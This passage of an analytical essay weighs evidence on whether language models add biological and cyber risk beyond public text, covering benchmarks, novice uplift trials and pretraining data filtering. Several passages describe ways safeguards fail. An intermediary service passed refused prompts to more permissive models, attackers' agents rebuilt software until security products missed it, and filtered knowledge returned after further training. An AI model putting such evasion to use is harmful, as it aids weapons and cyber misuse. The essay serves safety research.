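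The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, measures that ability. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. The questions are hard to answer by searching, which makes the test relevant to premise 3. It excludes explicitly hazardous material.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Beam, a recent language model, on a 279-question version of the virology test. The results cover only the 107 questions that don't require images. Experts score 21.1% on those questions, and the report places Beam among the highest-performing models. The experts' score looks low, probably because virology is broad and the questions are very specific. A model that scores higher has more knowledge across the field than a typical expert, but it may still have less than the specialist who wrote a particular question. According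 to the report, the test measures practical knowledge, not the ability to carry out a misuse from beginning to end.

A good written answer is also different from skill at a laboratory bench, which is where the argument about tacit knowledge applies. People use "tacit knowledge" to mean both know-how that could be put into words but seldom is and know-how that words cannot convey. A bicycle mechanic may know that a certain part tends to bend when the bicycle falls on its right side. She has never written this down because it seemed too minor, but she could, and somebody on a forum probably has. She can also feel when a bolt is tight enough, but no description can teach a beginner that feeling.

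A model can pass on the fact about the bent part if it appears anywhere in the corpus or if the model can infer it. Amodei and Anthropic's warnings about knowledge that people cannot find in textbooks are most plausible for facts like this one. Palacios's comparison with reassembling a Swiss watch is about the feel of the bolt. Both claims can be true, and the practical disagreement is about how much of a dangerous task depends on each kind of knowledge. A written test cannot settle that disagreement because it only covers knowledge that somebody could write down.

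Words can help a person acquire a skill even when they cannot convey it. A violin teacher's pupils learn faster than people who teach themselves because she hears what went wrong and tells them what to change. A model might help a laboratory novice in a similar way. But the teacher hears the mistake herself, while a chatbot usually has only the novice's account, and novices often fail to notice what matters. Photographs narrow that gap, which is one reason to take the image questions seriously. The direct way to find out whether a model helps is to test novices doing laboratory work, as a few researchers have now done.

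### Results that the corpus did not contain

A well-read person could, in principle, have given all the help described so far. A harder test of premise 2 is whether a model can produce something that nobody had written before its training ended.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tested this by training a model called talkie on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers or programming languages. They then showed it and similar models a few short Python programs and asked for new ones. Some of the new programs worked. Given a program that moved each letter five places forward in the alphabet, talkie wrote one that moved it back, by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

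Every correct program talkie wrote was either a single simple line or a slight change to one of the examples, and models trained on modern web text did far better. The filtering was also imperfect, since talkie picked up information about the United Nations. Still, the experiment shows that a model can do a little beyond what is in its corpus, and that how much it can do depends heavily on the corpus.

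Mathematics provides more impressive cases, though they need to be counted carefully. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps an online catalogue of them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI's vice president of science claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had not known about. The search was useful, and it shows that public information can be unknown even to the person most likely to know it, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself.

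Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later built a test that rules this out. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems that Bloom chose for their importance and difficulty from the 652 still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Nobody had published a solution to any of them, so a model trained before then could not have learned one. The models had no internet access, although Epoch gave them an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

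Epoch gave each of five models one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample after 15 hours and proved another after 16 hours. The other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in additional attempts with larger budgets. Epoch spent over $220,000 on computing across all its attempts. People and AI systems elsewhere have since solved more, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the problems as solved by 29 October, many of them by proofs that OpenAI released that month.

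These proofs are a problem for the argument about public text because they show that a model's output can follow entirely from public information and still tell people something none of them knew. Every proof in Lean follows by fixed rules from a short list of axioms that anyone can look up. In that sense, the public record already contained the answers to all the problems Astra solved, but mathematicians could not find them by reading it.

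A model can find a proof in a way that resembles what Swanson did. Quanta Magazine describes an AI proof that drew on a branch of mathematics no one had successfully applied to the problem before. Related techniques soon appeared in other mathematical results.

Astra still failed on 63 of the 68 problems, even though Epoch tried most of them several times. But the test may understate what models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's proof of another Erdős problem ran to 18 pages, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Even with a Lean check, a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether it matters, as SiliconANGLE points out about ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

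As in mathematics, a model working on software security can check its ideas. An attempted attack on a test system either works or fails, so the model can see the result and try again. It could therefore use what it learned about programming from public text to find a flaw that no search would turn up, because no document has ever described it.

### What practice and tools contribute

Astra produced its Erdős proofs by working for hours with a proof checker, algebra software and a programming language, rather than simply recalling them. It could also pass parts of the task to other copies of itself. Whenever the checker rejected a step, Astra gained information that was not in its training text.

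Developers use similar checks in reinforcement learning, a later part of training that reinforces a model's successful attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or only brings out those the model gained in pretraining.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that fine-tuning only brings out abilities a model already gained in pretraining. It reports that a model fine-tuned on just 1,000 worked examples matched the reasoning of an early OpenAI reasoning model. A thousand examples seem too few to teach reasoning from nothing, so the ability was probably already in the weights. The paper also concludes that no later training can produce an ability that pretraining never supplied. If that is right, the pretraining text limits what a model can do.

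The experiment supports the claim about that particular model better than it supports the general rule. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a newly pretrained model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It will complete the whole task about 0.1% of the time. If practice raises the chance for each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time. Pretraining had already supplied a version of every step, but practice still makes a noticeable difference to a person who relies on the model for help.

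A model can also pick up habits from other models. To turn talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues had Claude judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. An earlier version talked in lists after this training, a habit it is unlikely to have picked up from books published before 1931.

All this weakens both the claim that models add nothing to public text and the opposite claim that public text is where the risk comes from. If part of a model's ability comes from practice and tools, neither removing documents from the corpus nor regulating the corpus will affect that part. Epoch's results cannot show how large that part is, because they compare complete systems. Levine and colleagues came closer to isolating the corpus. They compared talkie with a model that had the same design and training compute but learned from modern web text. Talkie did worse on average, even after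 they removed questions that a person in 1930 could not have answered.

Models are likely to depend more on text and human experts in biology than in mathematics or software. Software can check a proof or a program quickly and cheaply, so a model can train on millions of them. A biology experiment takes days or weeks, uses up materials and often fails for reasons that nobody records. The best evidence that models can go beyond their corpus comes from mathematics, so it is a poor guide to how far they can do so in biology.

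## What trials and observed use have found

Researchers can test premise 4 by giving the same task to people who have only the internet and people who also have a model. Having someone build a bioweapon would be unethical, so "you can't test biology end to end," as Steph Guerra of RAND told the Financial Times in 2026. Researchers use substitutes, such as written plans, hard biology questions, or harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Models have helped people much more with some of these than with others.

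### Plans and answers

RAND and OpenAI each published a trial of this kind in January 2024, and neither found a statistically significant gain over using the internet alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the controlled studies that followed the first warnings gave limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do online. The RAND and OpenAI trials tested models from 2023 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

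Anthropic reached a different result in May 2025, when it tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped novices plan how to acquire a bioweapon. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe the uplift as "notable" and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to give the model a stricter safety designation. They also warn that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. In a group that size, one unusually able person can shift the average substantially. Anthropic was testing its own product, although the result was inconvenient for the company. Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger exercise and found a material gain only on radiological plans.

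Zhang and colleagues ran their own study of 57 novices doing "in silico" tasks, which are done entirely on a computer. Ten had no science background and answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one longer task, either with models or without. When working with models, participants could use several systems from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release partway through the study, Claude Opus 4. When working without models, they had ordinary web search. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

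Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. Overall, their accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), not of accuracy. The gain is still large, and the low end of the interval is well above 1, which would mean no difference.

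On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts who used the internet but no models scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts. Models working alone often beat novices using models, which suggests that the novices were ignoring good advice or asking poor questions. Most participants with models (89.6%) gave no sign of having trouble getting past the safeguards.

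The one set of tasks without a gain, a long design problem in virology, may be the most relevant to public text. Novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. For this problem alone, the researchers had given every participant the published paper describing the underlying method. They suspect that this removed the main advantage of having a model, because nobody had to find the right source. If so, much of the models' help on the other tasks was in finding and selecting public information. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the researchers had accidentally left a required part out of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to help.

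The study has other weaknesses. Ten people produced most of the written answers, and everyone knew whether they had a model. Some of the questions were available online in full, which led the researchers to stop collecting data early on one test. None of these problems seems large enough to explain a threefold gain. The study does not show whether people who give better answers can also do better hands-on work.

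### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on that comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research organisation. Earlier laboratory trials were pilots with ten or fewer participants, or covered only short tasks. This one had 153 participants and ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

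Most participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using LLMs, so that the group given them would know how to use them. Participants could then attend up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

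Participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials and in separate pieces that nobody could join into anything dangerous. They received goals but no methods, so they had to work out what each task required and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask anyone for help.

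The group with models could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the usual safety classifiers switched off. The researchers added new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 in August. They blocked every LLM they knew of for the internet group, including AI summaries in search results. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

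The trial's preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%). The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions counted as failures in both figures.

The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by about 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that with so few completions, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. If two more participants with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

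### What the trial could have detected

A test of significance asks how often luck alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the model. Here the answer was about 76% of the time, so the main outcome gives no sign of a benefit. It is a mistake to read this as a 76% chance that there was no benefit. To know what a null result rules out, a reader has to know how large an effect the trial would probably have caught. For groups of this size, the usual approximation is:

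smallest detectable difference ≈ (1.645 + 0.84) × standard error

The 1.645 comes from the trial's 5% significance test, which looked only for a benefit. The 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of passing that test if the benefit is real. The standard error measures how much the gap between the groups would vary by luck:

standard error = √[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/76 + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/77]

Here *p*₀ is the true completion rate without models and *p*₁ the true rate with them. Suppose *p*₀ is 6.6%, as in the internet group, and *p*₁ is 20%. The standard error is then about 5.4 percentage points, and the smallest detectable difference is about 13.4 points, the gap between the two rates. The trial therefore had a good chance of detecting a benefit from the models only if they roughly tripled the completion rate.

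Hong and colleagues made a similar calculation for odds ratios of 2 and 3. The middle two rows below show their figures as completion rates, and the other two rows come from the formula.

| True rate with models, if 6.6% without | Ratio | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 9.3% | 1.4 | about 15% |
| 12.3% | 1.9 | 36% |
| 17.4% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 20% | 3.0 | about 80% |

If models had nearly doubled novices' chances, the trial would have failed to detect the effect almost two-thirds of the time. With five completions in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant on the exact test the researchers used.

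From pilot work, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. Those rates would have given the trial a 90% chance of a significant result. In a companion survey, forecasters and subject experts predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than the researchers or the survey respondents expected, which left the trial weaker than planned.

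These failed predictions count against the more alarming claims about the models of mid-2025. About 95% of the people who had a chatbot did not finish, so the chatbots did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. But the trial does not show that the models added nothing. It would probably have missed a doubling of each person's chance of success, which would double the expected harm.

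### Signs of a smaller effect

Hong and colleagues also looked at outcomes that more people reached. On a basic cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, since a gap at least this large would occur by chance 5.9% of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with models finished this task about six days sooner and had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks.

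The researchers then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them. Counting steps is useful when few people finish, because someone who gets most of the way might succeed with more time. However, it also counts progress that may never lead to a finished task.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that LLMs multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. For the whole core sequence, the estimated ratio was 1.32, even though the observed ratio was below 1, because the pooled analysis also uses results from other tasks, where people with LLMs did better. Pooling is reasonable if the tasks draw on similar abilities, but misleading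 if LLMs help only with the easy ones.

The best single estimate available for novices doing laboratory work in mid-2025 is probably a gain of about 1.4-fold. It comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, and its uncertainty interval includes no effect and slightly worse performance. The interval also makes a gain much above 2.6-fold on a typical task unlikely.

### Why models helped more on the screen than at the bench

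The two novice studies used models from about the same time, but Zhang and colleagues found a threefold gain in accuracy, while Hong and colleagues found at most a modest gain in completed work.

Part of the difference comes from how well people did with only the internet. Many of the computer questions were hard to answer by searching, so people without a model did badly and had plenty of room to improve. Beginners in the laboratory trial could watch videos, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which surprised the researchers, who had thought the task depended on skills learned from a mentor. This is good evidence for the sceptics' view that public sources can already teach a fair amount of practical skill. It also shows that a model adds less when a good public explanation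 is easy to find.

Laboratory work also has more chances to fail than a written answer, which may need one correct judgement. The core sequence required success at three tasks, each with many steps. Someone with a 40% chance of success at each of three independent tasks has a 6.4% chance of completing all three. If an adviser raises one of those chances to 60%, the total rises to only 9.6%, and the trial would almost certainly not have detected an increase that small.

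The novice's ability to use the advice also matters. Hong and colleagues point out that the questions in virology tests are written in experts' language. A beginner may not know the right term, recognise a wrong answer, or mention the crucial detail. About 40% of participants in the group with models never uploaded a picture. People who used the models heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the weeks, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

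*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the replies. The laboratory trial found no sign that experience changed the effect, but it tested this only on the cell-growing task and only among people with very little experience. It did not cover trained scientists, who were Palacios's main worry. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory. Professionals therefore appear to meet some of the same limits.

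*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) challenges the explanation that a lack of tacit knowledge held back the trial's participants. The researchers, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compared participants' conversations with the models against their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on a task whose first step required no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right parts from a set and the right method for joining them.

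In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants with access to models who requested materials asked for the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, so the hands-on stage looked like the obstacle. But many of them had requested several parts, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks show that only 33 used the right parts in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%. The models had often given bad advice on a problem that a computer should handle well.

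This changes what the trial implies about future models, because developers can correct a model's mistakes about which parts to use, whereas a description may never teach someone how a movement feels. Still, the 41% is an upper estimate, because people who got the first step right may have been more careful or able than the rest. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed. Both bad advice and practical difficulty held novices back, and the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

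### Models released since the trial

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found in earlier models. The earlier models also handled badly written questions much worse, which matters for beginners. These findings are reasons to expect more uplift today, but they come from checking the models' advice. Nobody has yet observed a new group of novices following it.

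No known trial had tested novices using 2026 models at a laboratory bench by early November 2026. The newest public evidence concerns what models can do alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published that month, introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory results, including the ambiguous images and failed experiments that tidier tests leave out. Interpreting such results is closer to the help a struggling beginner needs, but the study did not include beginners.

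The delay has practical causes. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR does not regard money as the main barrier, because it estimates that two written biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Companies released two new models before the trial finished, and the results appeared six months after its last session.

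A more precise trial would cost more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 9.3%, which is about the size of the pooled estimate, a trial would need nearly 1,200 people in each group. At the same cost per person, that comes to roughly $30 million. Researchers could use smaller groups if they chose easier outcomes. Active Site explains that about half of participants succeeded at some individual tasks, and a difference is easier to detect at such rates. However, success at one task is weaker evidence of whether someone could complete the whole project. A new trial could also train people better in using models, or give them more time, since beginners outside a study have no fixed eight-week limit.

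Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, told the Financial Times that a jump in a model's cyber abilities is easy to detect, while finding one in biology typically takes "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". A company that releases a biology-capable model without such an experiment has to rely on written tests and judgement. There is no significant result for 2026 models only because nobody has published such an experiment on them.

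### What Anthropic reported about its users

Observed use can show what trials leave out, such as who seeks help and what they ask for. But it has no control group, and a company sees only what passes through its own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common misuse is.

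Five of the cases concern biology. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes three of them. In one, from May 2026, a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering a virus in ways that can serve vaccine research but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The request had come through an intermediary service that hid users' regions and, when Claude refused a prompt, passed it to more permissive models, so blocking the request may have changed little for that user. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back under new identities.

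In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a dangerous animal virus. Classifiers blocked the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models. The weaker models helped mainly with analysing data and designing studies, and Anthropic estimated that they provided only limited uplift. Another grant application came from a state-associated laboratory that said it had access to high-containment facilities. The remaining two cases involved work on toxins.

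None of these people resembles the novice in the trials. They seem to have had the training, colleagues and, in some cases, equipment that sceptics say an ordinary attacker lacks. The help they sought also fits poorly with the argument about public text, because no library holds an analysis of a scientist's own data or a draft of his grant application. How much the model sped up or improved the work therefore matters more than whether the underlying biology was public. Anthropic's estimate of that effect in the second case was "limited".

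Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the cases before publication, called them "chilling examples" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The cases provide less basis for estimating harm than that phrase suggests. The research in all of them could have peaceful uses, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's interpretation because it withheld the institutions, countries and techniques. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them "ordinary civilian science" (The Western Journal, 2026).

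In the same article, Anthropic says its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. This is compatible with its earlier finding of uplift from Opus 4, which concerned novices making plans. Anthropic is expressing uncertainty about its current models and does not claim that they do help experts.

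Anthropic is much more definite about cyberattacks. It says AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" that once separated state-backed groups from lone operators. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login credentials from more than 40 companies' cloud systems in about 34 hours. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had agents check whether security products detected its software and rebuild it if they did.

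Criminals searched the internet for exposed passwords and unprotected systems before they had AI, as Anthropic acknowledges. The model supplied speed and labour more than secret knowledge, so these cases count directly against the inference that public information means no added risk. They also have identifiable victims. But Anthropic judges uplift here by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, without a comparison group, and some of these attackers might have done considerable damage without AI.

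Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, judged after the September disclosures that chatbots such as Claude had so far had a relatively limited net effect on biosecurity risk. The Greek news site enikos.gr reported his view in 2026 from an analysis in the New York Times. This is one expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the laboratory trial reasonably well. In the same analysis, Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, stressed that a chatbot can offer a malicious user much more than a web search. Both views can be true if models greatly improve people's understanding but only slightly improve their chance of finishing the work, which is roughly what the trials found in 2025. Endy expects the balance to change as developers build models specifically for biological research.

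## What happens when hazardous text is removed from training

Besides running trials with people, researchers can compare a model trained on a full corpus with one trained on the same corpus without its hazardous documents. If a dangerous ability comes from public text, the second model should lack it. If the second model still has the ability, it must come from knowledge inferred from the remaining text, or from practice or tools.

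Data filtering removes hazardous documents from the training corpus. If it succeeded, it would help both sides of the argument. It would support premise 2, because the model could not reproduce what its corpus never contained. It would also show that developers can choose how much hazardous knowledge a model has, and a regulator could set rules for that choice. The filtered documents remain on the internet, where people and any model with a search tool can still read them.

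### How a filter works

The fullest public account comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, or at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They tried to stop a model from learning "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Their procedure had five steps:

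1. Screen by keyword. A language model compiled a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the target subjects, and software searched the whole corpus for them. About 92% of documents contained too few of the terms to need a further check.
2. Classify the rest. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the target knowledge.
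3. Remove and replace. Software dropped the documents that scored above a threshold. Scientific documents that the classifier had cleared took their place, so that the corpus kept a similar share of science.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the filtered corpus.
5. Test it on both hazardous and ordinary knowledge, alongside a model that trained on everything.

When hazardous documents are rare, even an accurate classifier flags many harmless ones. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous, and a classifier catches 95% of the hazardous ones but also flags 2% of the others. It will flag 950 hazardous documents and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95% of what it removes is harmless. If a keyword screen first cuts the pool to 80,000 documents without losing any hazardous ones, the classifier will flag only 1,580 harmless ones. A real classifier would probably have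 a higher error rate on the smaller pool, because a harmless paper that uses virology terms is hard to tell from a hazardous one.

In a late stage of pretraining that used more specialised text, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword screen alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the screen and classifier together removed 4.96%. The classifier classified as harmless nearly half of the documents that the keywords caught.

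The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as the training, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. Fixing a mistake can take far more computing, because the filter has to run before training. A company that later finds a gap in the filter must train the model again or rely on other safeguards.

### What the filtered models could still do

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every pretraining document that the keyword screen caught (8.42% of the total), without running the classifier.

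The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing at random, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. This left 868 questions. They also built a harder version, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but still scored above chance, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for such questions. The researchers saw no loss from filtering on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading.

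A low score could mean that a model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge and does not use it. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining often leave the knowledge in place but keep the model from using it. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained the filtered models further on unrelated encyclopedia text, and the missing knowledge did not reappear. The models also withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier post-training safeguards. The researchers concede that this is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Still, these results are good evidence that the knowledge was mostly absent from the weights, as expected if the claim about the corpus is correct.

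The filter did much less when the researchers supplied the missing text. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model that was never trained on a hazardous paper can therefore still answer questions about it if a user or a search tool provides the text. Circuit breaking, a different safeguard that uses further training to scramble a model's internal processing of hazardous material, did impair this ability. But no combination of safeguards withstood the strongest attack in the study.

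The researchers chose questions that a non-expert could answer easily from the abstract, so the test shows only that supplied text can replace a missing fact. Diagnosing a failed experiment requires broad background knowledge, and the test does not show that a few documents can replace it. No single page contains that knowledge, and a model without it may not search for the right information.

Filtering also seems to remove some abilities better than others. Earlier studies filtered out toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost anything. If so, filtering that works for biology may not work for a skill such as hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

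### Anthropic's experiment

In the same month, Anthropic reported a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about all four kinds of CBRN weapon. They compared six ways of finding it, from matching a list of names to having Claude judge each document against written rules. They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they used Claude to generate harmful and harmless examples.

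The best method used a large Claude model and had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of hazardous documents that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Running that model over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used a much smaller one that scored 0.94. They also tried having the large model check the small one's decisions. Models trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on everything. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the generated examples. If so, a classifier's test score is a poor guide to how filtering with it will affect a model, and developers have to train the model to find out.

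With the chosen filter, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which Anthropic describes as a 33% reduction. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant drop, and the mathematics results were noisy.

Two-thirds of the measured knowledge therefore remained. The filter may have missed some hazardous documents, or the model may have inferred the answers from harmless ones, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The choice of threshold probably explains part of the contrast with *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic chose one that left useful abilities intact, while O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Chen and colleagues did not test whether later training or text supplied to the model would bring the knowledge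 back, but recommended that others do so.

Companies publish little about the filters they use in their products. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from an open-weight model's training data. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large laboratories "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining, so outsiders cannot check how much such a filter removed or what difference it made.

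### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter must keep or drop a whole page, even if only one paragraph is unwanted. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French although its corpus was meant to be English, because English pages occasionally quoted a French sentence. A developer using a document filter to remove the French would also have to discard a lot of good English text.

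Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and tried to preserve the model's ability in the closely related field of biology. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In another, they also replaced those tokens with a blank marker, so the model never saw them. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

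Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and the filter had more effect on the larger ones. At the largest size, a model trained with the second version predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model that had used one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Measuring text prediction overstates the effect of this kind of filter, because the filter interferes directly with prediction, so they also gave the models exams. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Their written answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

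In these experiments, the models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, although some researchers had worried that a model without hazardous knowledge could not recognise a hazardous question and refuse it. The models were small, though, and medicine is a much broader subject than weapons. A filter for a narrow subject has to find far fewer passages, many of which may look like ordinary science.

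### Biological models trained without viruses

Developers of biological AI models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences much as language models learn from text, have used filtering as their main safeguard. They usually release these models with open weights, so they cannot rely on monitoring users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins, which substantially weakened the model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins, with little loss elsewhere. The effect on Evo 2 is harder to judge because no one knows how well it would have performed with the missing genomes.

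Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison themselves by training pairs of protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. One of their tests asked how well a model's predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The table shows how much the scores rose between the smallest and largest models:

| Proteins tested | Rise without filtering | Rise with all viral proteins removed |
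|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Increasing model size improved the filtered models almost as much as the unfiltered ones on ordinary proteins, but only about a third as much on viral proteins. Most of this shortfall came from one family of viruses, which the unfiltered models also predicted best in a related test. For several other families, the researchers could not be confident that the filter affected mutation predictions at all.

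The researchers also removed narrower sets of viruses in the related test, which measured how well a model filled in hidden parts of a protein. The models got worse mainly on the virus families they had not seen, and did not readily make up for the missing data with what they had learned from related viruses. That is encouraging for proposals such as Biosecurity Data Levels, which would restrict the most hazardous data. A language model may make up for missing text more easily, because papers, textbooks and forum posts often describe the same idea in different ways.

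Further training can restore knowledge that a filter excluded. In these protein models, it took little further training to do so, though larger models needed more. Maiwald and colleagues therefore call filtering moderately effective but not durable. They trained each model only once, and they measured predictions about proteins but did not test whether anyone could use those predictions to do harm.

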